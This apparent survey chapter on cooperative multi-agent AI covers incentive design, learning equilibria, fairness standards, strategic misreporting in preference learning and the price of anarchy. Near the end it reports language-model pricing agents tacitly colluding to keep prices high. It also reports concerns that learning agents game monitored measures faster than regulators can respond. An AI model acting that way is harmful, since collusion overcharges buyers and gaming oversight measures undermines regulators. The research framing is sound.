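The third sense of stability is how the agents respond to an outside change. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trained a planning agent to raise two learners' total reward by giving them bonuses and penalties, then switched the planning agent off. The planning agent chooses the bonuses and penalties by predicting how they will change the learners' next update, because they affect the total only through what the learners do later.

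Baumann tested three games in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. They differ in what an agent gets when only one cooperates:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone defector gets | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Lone cooperator gets | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation without the planning agent | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planning agent | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
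| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived in Stag Hunt because it is already an equilibrium there. The learners had failed to find it on their own, but once the payments brought them to it, neither had a reason to leave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gains 1 as soon as the fines stop, so cooperation collapsed. The results in Chicken fell in between and varied a great deal from run to run. The agents also lost less when cooperation collapsed in Chicken, since a cooperator and a defector together still get 5.5 out of a possible 6.

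In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planning agent gave out less and less reward over time. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to penalising defection once defection had become rare. So a stable system can still depend on the threat of a penalty even when it looks as though it no longer needs incentives.

A designer can use the same reasoning to tell when a temporary bonus would be enough in the running example. At α = 0.7, an agent at "both R" loses 1.6 by switching to L by itself, so a bonus for L of slightly more than 1.6 would move both agents. The designer could then withdraw the bonus, because an agent that left L by itself would lose 1.2. At α = 0.4, the bonus would have to be permanent.

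Baumann also tried a planning agent that could only move reward from one learner to the other, as in reward sharing with a balanced budget. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to an average of 69.2% in Stag Hunt, with a spread consistent with three complete failures in ten runs. When both agents defect in Stag Hunt, redistribution can't make both worse off, which would be the most direct way to get them to stop defecting.

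The method was less reliable when the planning agent had to estimate the value of its payments from experience. Cooperation then reached only 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken. In the Coin Game, where the agents move around a grid, cooperation ranged from slight to moderate across five runs, and in one run a player ended up worse off than if both had grabbed every coin.

### Choosing the learner is also a move

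The people who deploy the agents can deviate too, by choosing a different learning algorithm. Suppose two ordinary learners play Baumann's version of Chicken and settle at the Nash equilibrium where agent 1 cooperates and gets 2, while agent 2 defects and gets 3.5. If agent 1's user had instead submitted a program that always defects, agent 2 would have adapted by cooperating, and agent 1's user would have got 3.5.

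Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, in which each principal submits an algorithm and receives the long-run average reward it earns. A learning equilibrium is a set of algorithms in which no principal would gain by submitting a different one. The idea goes back to Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2003. Clifton and Riché add that the outcome should be good by some social welfare function the principals have agreed on.

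Their algorithm for two players works in blocks of time:

1. If the other agent followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block, spend part of this block learning the policy that maximises the agreed welfare function, then follow that policy for the rest.
2. If the other agent deviated, spend part of this block learning a policy that punishes it, then follow that one instead.

The punishment lasts one block at a time, so an agent that returns to the agreement can regain cooperation. A permanent punishment would also deter deviation, but one mistake would end cooperation for good.

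Clifton and Riché proved that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium, and that the agents' policies converge to a pair that no small change would improve. The proof assumes that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm, that punishment leaves a deviator worse off than cooperating would, and that the distant past stops affecting rewards. The last assumption excludes worlds with lasting damage, such as a patch of apples that never grows back.

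An agent usually sees its partner's actions but not the algorithm behind them. Clifton and Riché built a practical version that fits two models to the partner's actions, a cooperative learner and an unrestricted one, and uses a statistical test to decide between them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly random rewards, two such agents learned to cooperate. Against an ordinary selfish learner, the agent detected the defection and punished it, and both ended up defecting. The selfish learner's user would have done better to submit the cooperative algorithm, as the theory requires. Clifton and Riché assumed that each agent knew how fast a cooperative partner would learn, which makes deviations easier to spot.

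### Agents trained apart

Agents from different developers may all be willing to cooperate and still fail to do so. One reason is that they have different conventions. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) consider a new agent that joins an established population. They assume that each member does nearly as well as it could have with any single fixed action, and that any two members achieve results close to a good equilibrium. The newcomer may still fail to cooperate with them, because they may use an arbitrary signal or handshake that the newcomer has never seen.

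A newcomer to a population of agents can learn by watching its members play with each other. Copying a member completely would take an enormous amount of data, because its actions may depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues propose copying a member only until the pair has reached a good joint pattern, then sticking to that pattern whatever happens. A partner that learns sensibly will either keep to the pattern or switch to something that suits it better. This method relies on the population having good habits. If its members have settled on poor ones, the newcomer cannot learn to do well with them by watching.

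Conventions such as which side of the road to drive on are easy to agree on because nobody minds which side is chosen. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that agreement is harder when several outcomes are good for everyone but better for some than for others. Agents may then follow different, equally defensible standards of fairness.

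The simplest example is a version of a classic game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Their payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 each if they choose differently.

| Standard | What it maximises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of payoffs | Bach (5 against 4) |
| Egalitarian | Lowest payoff | Stravinsky (2 against 1) |
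| Nash | Product of payoffs | A shared coin toss between the two (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either alone) |

An agent trained to maximise the sum goes to hear Bach, and one trained to protect the worse-off person goes to hear Stravinsky. Both get nothing, although each is cooperative by its own standard and neither tried to exploit the other. Disagreement would be less reasonable if one option had payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other had payoffs of 1 and 11. The second option would be worse by any impartial standard, since its sum, minimum and product are all lower.

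Stastny and colleagues tested the argument by training pairs of agents together and then matching agents from different pairs. They used two kinds of learning algorithm already known to produce cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, agents from different pairs generally cooperated. In the repeated concert game and an unequal version of the Coin Game, agents did slightly worse with agents from other pairs than with their training partners if both had the same standard, and much worse if their standards differed.

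The unequal Coin Game also shows how disagreement can turn into conflict. The players earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one benefits more. An agent concerned with equality therefore lets the other player take some coins alone to make up the difference. A partner trained to maximise the total treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards instead of one. When an agent notices its partner following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits no acceptable standard. In the concert game, this brought the agents close to the best achievable outcomes, and coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common.

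If one agent accepts both standards and the other insists on equality, they will always end up with equality, even if the flexible agent's principal prefers the other standard. Each principal therefore has a reason to list only the standard it prefers, but if both do so and their preferences differ, the agents fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental. Principals could avoid it by agreeing on a standard before they deploy their agents, as Clifton and Riché recommend, although they would then have to bargain over the standard themselves. In the experiments, each agent also knew the other's rewards, whereas people who stand to gain from a particular standard may not report their rewards honestly.

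## Whose preferences count, and will people report them honestly?

Picking a standard of fairness is a moral choice that no training method can make for the principals. The machine also has to learn what each person wants, and people who know how it will use their answers may gain by answering dishonestly.

### Three welfare functions, three answers

Suppose a care robot serves three people who share a house, and it can follow one of three schedules. The table shows how much each person values each schedule.

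| Schedule | Ann | Ben | Carla | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | 1 | **19** | 80 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | **126** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

Maximizing the sum of the payoffs leads to X, maximizing their product leads to Y, and maximizing the minimum leads to Z. All three use the same payoffs, so measuring preferences more accurately would not determine which one to maximize.

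The result also depends on the units. If Carla's payoffs were ten times as large, the sum would pick Z and the minimum would pick X, while the product would still pick Y. But the product depends on where zero is set, and adding 10 to every payoff would make it pick X. Preference comparisons cannot fix either problem, because they don't set a zero point and cannot distinguish strong feelings from consistent answers. Someone therefore has to decide how one person's payoffs compare with another's.

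The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences over gambles obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of individual payoffs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify its approach. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. One can also reject the first condition on grounds of fairness. If the robot can take only one person out today, and Ann and someone else are equally keen to go, the sum treats tossing a coin as no better than choosing Ann.

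Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show that a weighted sum can fail to select a balanced option. A robot taxi has time to give three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B, or one in each. With weight *w* on A and 1 − *w* on B, the balanced option scores 1. It beats three rides in A only if *w* is below 1/3, and it beats two rides in B only if *w* is above 1/2, so no weights select it. Multiplying the two ride counts does select it, because the other two options score 0.

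A machine that maximises the product of users' totals has to track how much each user has already received. Suppose it can either give two users 1 each or give the first user 10 and the second nothing. Equal shares give the higher product if both users start with nothing, but if the second user already has 10 and the first has nothing, the unequal choice gives a product of 100 and the equal one only 11. Standard reinforcement learning methods choose actions from the current state alone, so they can't account for this difference unless the state includes a running total for each user. Peng and colleagues provide an algorithm that keeps these totals and guarantees near-optimal results when the number of users is small and fixed.

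### One machine, several people

In a one-person assistance game, the person has no reason to mislead the machine because they share a reward. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the game to several people, each with a private reward. It has two stages:

1. Each person acts for a while in their own way and earns reward from doing so.
2. The machine infers from this what everyone wants, then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

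The machine optimises a sum over people, but each person cares only about their own part of it. For example, a thermostat learns from Ann, who likes 18 degrees, and Ben, who likes 22. Each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and their favourite. To minimise total discomfort, the thermostat sets the room to the average of the two temperatures they choose while it is learning. If both are honest, it settles on 20 degrees and each has a discomfort of 4.

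If Ben turns the dial to 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Ann's discomfort rises to 16, and the total doubles from 8 to 16. Ann could respond by choosing 14, which would bring the thermostat back to 20 after a training period that is unpleasant for both.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration against a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. They compare this kind of exaggeration to the extreme messages that pranksters sent to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Tay was making racist comments within 24 hours.

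### Gibbard's theorem

A better rule for combining preferences cannot remove the problem entirely. A rule is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may have any preferences and the rule involves no chance, a straightforward rule must either let one person dictate the outcome or allow only two outcomes. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that involve chance, showing that a straightforward one must be a lottery over rules that each either have only two possible outcomes or let one person choose from a menu.

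A voter can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. Three people vote on options A, B and C, and a random draw breaks ties. The first voter values A at 0.6, B at 0.4 and C at 0, and the other two vote for B and C. If the first voter honestly votes for A, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for B instead, B wins outright, which is worth 0.4. Honesty might have been better if the other two had voted differently, so the first voter has to guess what they will do.

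Gibbard's theorem applies to assistance games when people care little about the reward they earn in the first stage. Fickinger and colleagues avoided this result by making that reward matter more.

### When honest behaviour pays

Let β be the weight that a person puts on the reward from their own actions, compared with the reward from what the machine does later. Each person then maximises

*β · Rᵢ(own actions) + Rᵢ(machine's actions)*

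If voters also receive the option they vote for, with β = 1, the honest vote is now worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and the dishonest one 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so this voter does better by voting honestly. But a voter with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still do better by lying. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that the share of possible payoffs that can make lying worthwhile falls from one third at β = 0 to one ninth at β = 1.

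A large enough β makes every rule straightforward. The argument compares the least a person can lose by misleading the machine with the most they can gain:

- If all rewards are whole numbers, acting less than optimally costs at least β. If the machine's behaviour is worth between 0 and *M* to each person, a lie can gain at most *M*, so honesty is best when **β > M**.
- For other rewards, let γ be the smallest possible loss from acting less than optimally. Honesty is best when **β > M/γ**.

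The result assumes that states and actions are finite in number, that everyone maximises their own reward, and that nobody's reward from their own actions depends on what the others do. The paper defines *M* as the largest reward in a single step, but the argument works only if *M* limits the total reward from the machine's whole run. If the machine acts for 100 steps and each can be worth up to 5, *M* has to be 500.

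The thermostat shows why γ matters. With a dial that turns smoothly, Ben can exaggerate by a tiny amount at almost no cost. He then does best by choosing 22 + 4/(4β + 1) degrees if Ann is honest:

| Weight on own actions (β) | Ben chooses | Thermostat settles on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 22.8 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 22.1 | 20.05 |

Ben's lie shrinks as β grows but never disappears, because γ is zero. If the dial moved only in whole degrees, a β above 1.75 would keep him honest.

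In the version by Fickinger and colleagues, people operate the robot themselves for a number of rounds before it acts once on its own. The longer this first stage lasts, the more weight people put on their own actions. If someone's favourite option is worth 1 and the next best is worth 0.9, and each person has more than 100 rounds, they can't gain by choosing their favourite less than 90% of the time. During those rounds, though, the robot isn't doing what is best for the group.

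The main weakness of this solution is that people have to earn most of the reward through their own work, so the guarantee is weakest when the machine does far more for them than they could do for themselves.

Honest behaviour may also reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest sum, 0.8, but neither person would choose it because it is nobody's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people take turns and carrying out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which gives them a reason to choose their lower-ranked options too. With *m* options, the best possible sum is then at most √(*m* log *m*) times what the machine achieves, up to a constant factor. For 100 options, √(*m* log *m*) is roughly 21, so the guarantee is weak. The analysis also assumes that each person's payoffs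 add up to the same total, which is itself a decision about how to compare people.

### What payments can secure

Payments can also discourage lying. In the house with the care robot, suppose the robot maximises the sum of the reported payoffs and Carla falsely claims that schedule Z is worth 15 to her. Z then wins with a total of 23, and Carla gets 4 instead of 1. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, she must pay for the loss her report causes the others. Ann and Ben's combined payoff falls from 18 to 8, so Carla pays 10 and ends up worse off than if she had been honest.

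No payments can do the same for the minimum or the product. Ann can claim that Y and Z are worth nothing to her, and both functions will then pick X, which gives her 10. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that this is a general limit, and *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) sets out the conditions. There must be at least three options, people may value them in any way, every option must be a possible result, and the rule must not involve chance. If payments can then make honesty everyone's best strategy, the rule must pick the option *a* that maximises

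*λ₁ · v₁(a) + … + λₙ · vₙ(a) + κ(a)*

Here *vᵢ(a)* is what option *a* is worth to person *i*. The weights λᵢ cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. The constant κ(*a*) lets the designer favour certain options whatever people report, as a city might favour a low-emission route. The designer can therefore maximise a weighted sum, but cannot achieve a goal such as equal commuting times. Kwon and colleagues could train cars for that goal because their method treated the agents' reported losses as true.

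The theorem also assumes that a person's payoff is the value of the option minus the payment, so money is worth the same to everyone. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) relaxes this assumption for one class of preferences, provided nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy. The rule must then maximise a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay. Equal weights would not give everyone equal influence, because rich people can usually pay more for the same benefit.

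### Honest answers in preference training

Training on preference comparisons creates the same incentives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators answer strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. Guarantees against corrupted data offer limited help because they hold only up to a certain share of bad answers, and every annotator may have a reason to lie.

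Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can manipulate two existing methods designed for diverse preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest labeller can reduce everyone's average reward to almost nothing. In the proof's example, this labeller disagrees strongly with the rest and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

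A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a result closely related to Gibbard's theorem to show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* labellers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total.

They get around this limit with extra assumptions and a median. Their algorithm fits a separate reward to each labeller's answers, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Suppose three people put weights of 1, 2 and 9 on speed. If the third claims 90 instead, the average rises from 4 to 31, but the median stays at 2.

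Labellers can still gain slightly by lying, because the estimates are imperfect. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each labeller's comparisons must also cover the whole range of possible policies, because a lie could push the system towards any of them. The most restrictive assumption is that the machine can adjust every feature independently. A car that can go faster only by being less safe violates this assumption.

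Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary training on pooled answers. They show that if each person's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone as picking a labeller at random for each question and giving that person's answer. If 70 out of 100 labellers consistently prefer answer A, the model gives A about 70% of the time. A labeller who prefers A but votes for B only makes A less common, and labellers can't exaggerate because only the direction of each vote counts.

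This doesn't contradict the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because they studied methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and then optimise a combined score. The protection in pooled training also requires that labellers answer consistently, that the questions in training match those in use, and that the model keeps answering at random in these proportions. A developer who made the model always give the highest-scoring answer would lose this protection.

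Ignoring how strongly people feel also has a drawback. If nine people slightly prefer A and one would suffer badly from it, the random-labeller rule still picks A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that in the worst case, such rules can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total welfare. They then used people's choices in four existing datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers) to estimate the loss, and found it was limited in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed in how much it mattered to them.

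Some of the 2,387 annotators who supplied the chatbot data would have been worse off than with a model that answered at random, whether the designer maximised the sum of payoffs, used ordinary training or used a strategyproof rule. A designer can prevent this by maximising the sum subject to a minimum payoff for each person, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The average payoff falls as the minimum rises, mainly because of a few people whose wishes conflict with everyone else's. The minimum also gives people a new reason to exaggerate how badly off they are.

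Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set these weights and minimums. They point out that developers already set the weights implicitly when they choose who labels the data.

Other researchers try to reward honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to adjust workers' weights over time so that honest workers gain more influence or payment than dishonest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method that gives more weight to the most accurate labellers. That makes sense for expert knowledge, where some answers are right, but it is hard to say what accuracy means for matters of taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions older payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that encourage honest subjective answers when nobody can check them.

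An honest answer may still not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot, especially about values. Removing the least consistent annotators from their data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. But filtering also changes whose preferences count, and people who are torn about a question may be inconsistent for good reason.

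### Keeping disagreement visible

A designer can also combine people's preferences while the system is running instead of during training. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023), simulated drivers vote on how a traffic light should behave. Each driver wants the light to minimise either the number of stops or the waiting time for all traffic. A separate neural network for each goal scores the two possible actions, keeping the current green light or switching. Every five seconds, the system polls the drivers approaching the junction and uses their votes to weight the scores.

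Suppose 60% vote for fewer stops and 40% for shorter waits, and the networks give these scores:

| | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer stops | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Shorter waits | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Weighted by votes | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The light switches, because the action matters much more for waiting times than for stops. Under majority voting, only the first row would count, so the light would stay as it is.

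A traffic light trained only to minimise stops never switched, so drivers on one road waited forever. A light trained only to minimise waiting switched constantly. Voting produced a reasonable balance in all six traffic conditions, and proportional voting beat majority voting in four of them. In light traffic, however, a single reward that multiplied the two goals did better than voting.

No real drivers took part. Korecki and colleagues split the preferences evenly between the two goals and assumed that everyone voted honestly. They note that Gibbard's theorem is a problem only when there are more than two options, so adding a third goal, such as safety, could make strategic voting worthwhile.

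In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) represent disagreement by learning several sets of priorities. They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but differ in how much they care about it. People compare two recordings, saying which is better on each value and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the method learns one shared reward for each value, groups people with similar priorities, and trains a policy for each group.

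| | Firefighting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, saving lives at all costs | Reaching the destination, safety, comfort |
| Simulated people | 15, with 5 sets of priorities | 28, with 14 sets of priorities |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted correctly | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Same, for the best rival method | 92.2% | 89.0% |

In the driving task, the method used about five groups to represent 14 sets of priorities and still predicted most answers. Some people would therefore get a policy that only roughly fits them. In some runs, two groups with different priorities ended up with the same policy. All the people were simulated, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the method, for one-off decisions, on real-world data.

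Separate policies work when each group can have its own machine, such as a car that drives the way its owner likes. Everyone at a junction shares the same traffic light, so the designer would still need a welfare function to choose between the groups.

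## Are the outcomes good for users and for everyone else?

Even when the people involved have agreed on a welfare function and reported their preferences honestly, making the agents care more about the result does not always help the group. It helps in the four-driver network, but in other networks it can make the group do worse. A team that does well by its own measure can also harm people whose interests its rewards leave out.

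### When concern for others makes things worse

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study agents that each minimise

*(1 − α) · own cost + α · total cost*

This is the mixed reward again, with the total cost as the common task and α as the mixing weight. In a congestion game, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource gets slower as more agents use it. If delays grow in proportion to use, the price of anarchy in the worst possible network is

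*(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)*

In congestion games with linear delays, the price of anarchy (the worst-case ratio of total delay at equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay) rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for entirely altruistic ones. Caragiannis and colleagues derived this bound in 2010, and Chen and colleagues found a small network that reaches it exactly.

In their example with α = 1, three drivers share three main roads, which take 2 minutes for each car on them, and three side roads, which take 1 minute for each car. Every driver has a short route (one main road and one side road) and a long route (two main roads and one side road). If all three take their short routes, no two share a road, and each trip takes 3 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries two cars, and each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

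The table shows what happens if they start on the long routes and switch one at a time.

| Drivers on their short route | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Driver 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| Drivers 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A selfish driver 1 switches to save a minute. That makes switching worthwhile for driver 2 and then for driver 3, and they reach the best total. An altruistic driver 1 has no reason to switch, because switching alone would save it a minute but add a minute to driver 3's trip, leaving the total at 27. All three drivers can stay at that total, three times the best one, indefinitely.

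The problem can occur even without the tie in this example. If the main roads took 1.9 minutes per car, the first switch would raise the total from 25.8 to 25.9, so altruists would refuse to make it, even though the best total is 8.7. Drivers who put less than 90% of their weight on the total would still switch.

An altruistic agent considers the harm its own move would do to others, but not the improvements that would follow once they adapted. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, explain the result by noting that altruists accept more situations as stable. Some are worse than any that selfish agents would accept, and others are better. The climbing game poses a similar problem because its agents also need to move together to reach the best outcome.

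Sharing the cost of a service can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two agents split the cost of a service priced at 4, although another priced at 1 would serve them both. An agent that switches alone pays 1 instead of 2, but the total bill rises from 4 to 5 because the other agent still uses the old service. A selfish agent switches, but at α = 0.5 switching and staying are equally good, so the pair may keep paying four times what they need to.

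Altruism helps in some kinds of games. The table gives the bounds Chen and colleagues derive or report, as multiples of the lowest possible total cost.

| Game | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Congestion, best equilibrium (at most) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Two agents splitting costs, worst equilibrium | 2 | 4 | No limit |
| Each agent picks one resource from the same list, without randomising | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
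| Congestion with very many tiny agents | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

City traffic has thousands of drivers who each add very little delay, so it is probably best described by the last row, which favours altruism. A few large delivery fleets, or a handful of programs sharing a computer, are closer to the first row. The table gives limits on how bad outcomes can get in the worst network, and these don't show which equilibrium the agents will reach. In 2014, Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of which pattern prevails in practice.

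### Cars rewarded for their effect on others

Chen and colleagues point out that their altruists behave as if they had to pay a toll equal to the delay they cause other people. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put such a toll into the rewards of simulated self-driving cars. Each car *j* receives

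*rⱼ = −(own travel time) − β · Σᵢ tanh(delay that car j causes car i)*

The tanh function limits how much the delay to any one driver can count. The researchers measure the delays by rerunning the traffic simulation without car *j*, much as difference rewards compare a team with and without one member.

The main test has 22 drivers and two routes. Route 0 is shorter, but its traffic must give way where the routes meet. Route 1 is slightly longer and has priority, so a car that takes it can hold up several others. In one example, a car on route 1 delayed a car on route 0 by 21 seconds. All 22 drivers are human at first and settle on route 0. Ten then switch to self-driving cars, which learn their routes from scratch while the 12 remaining humans stay on route 0.

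The table shows average travel times in seconds after training, when the cars' rewards counted the delay to every other driver. UCB, MAPPO and IDQN are three standard learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Selfish cars: cars | Selfish cars: humans | Socially aware cars: cars | Socially aware cars: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
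| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Everyone arrived sooner, and with two of the three algorithms the cars came close to the best routes after as few as 100 simulated days. This benefit comes from faster learning. Route 0 is the best choice for each car as well as for the group, so the selfish cars had nothing to gain from taking route 1 but hadn't learned that yet. The test therefore doesn't contradict the bounds on altruism, which concern where agents settle, not how quickly they get there. Psarou and colleagues argue that their reward leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but they assume that whatever helps a car also helps the others.

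Another test used a model of the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where selfish and group interests differ. Ten of the 111 travellers used self-driving cars. When these cars took into account their effect on everyone, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, or about 0.02%, which is well within the variation between runs. Six of the ten cars had shorter trips, one by only 0.03 seconds. Together the ten cars saved about 7 seconds, nearly all of it from one car. Longer training might achieve more, since the training was short, but so far there is little evidence that the method helps when interests conflict.

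It also takes a lot of computation. With ten cars and two routes, there are 1,024 combinations of choices, and measuring every car's effect in each one takes 10,240 extra simulations.

### When the team's gain is somebody else's loss

In one version of the experiment, the cars counted only the delays they caused each other. In the small network this made little difference, because what helped these cars also helped the human drivers. In a market, the interests of people inside and outside the group conflict, because sellers who cooperate can charge buyers more.

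Economists call it algorithmic collusion when independent pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea to about 2015 and credits Calvano and colleagues' 2020 work with making it a subject of heated debate. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts how Calvano and colleagues had two reinforcement learners set prices repeatedly, given only the history of the game. The learners arrived at high prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and both then returned to the high price.

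Lee ran a larger version of that market with four sellers, each using a language model. Making one unit costs 1.

| | Competitive equilibrium | Joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Share of demand that goes unserved | 2% | 24% |

High prices should be hard to maintain here. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 and the others 0.08 each. Lee told each model to maximise its long-run profit, didn't mention coordination, and gave the models no way to communicate. In markets where all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers earned none of it, but buyers didn't benefit, because the GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly price.

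Lee used the cheapest model from each company with reasoning turned down, so the ranking is weak evidence about stronger models. Mixing models among sellers did not reliably protect buyers. Mixed markets that included Gemini sellers were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini sellers did the most to raise the price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, who charged a few cents less.

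Real markets provide some evidence too. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Researchers disagree about whether this is collusion in the usual sense. Some of the high prices in experiments may arise because the programs stop exploring too early. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods can also overcharge, without any threats or punishments. Buyers pay the same either way, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a ban on punishing rivals would not prevent high prices that come from a statistical error. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) says that competition law concentrates on explicit agreements, so high prices that programs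 reach without one are generally legal. It also describes families of learning algorithms that provably reach the competitive equilibrium, and a regulator could require sellers to use them.

None of these sellers had a cooperative objective. A shared reward would probably have made the result worse for buyers, because the four sellers would have aimed directly for the monopoly price. Judged only by the sellers' profits, monopoly is the ideal outcome and competition loses them more than half of what they could earn. A designer judging a cooperative objective therefore has to ask whom the cooperation harms. If the welfare function leaves out the buyers, it will give the wrong answer however well the agents maximise it.

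### Agents that adapt faster than regulators

One response is to limit what the agents may do or to monitor some measure of harm. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) doubt that this will be enough when several agents are learning at once. They worry about a version of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less useful once people or machines learn to respond to it strategically. They think that training agents together, so that they anticipate each other's reactions, could worsen this problem rather than prevent it, because the agents can adjust to one another before any human regulator has time to step in.

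Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. They also see a risk of cascading power cuts if learning agents manage an electricity grid. The trading programs were not a team with a shared reward, so the crash is evidence of how fast interacting programs can cause damage, not of the effects of cooperation.

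Gilbert and colleagues propose three safeguards:

1. **Show that the system is viable.** Designers should draw on knowledge of the field and compare the results with those of more conventional methods.
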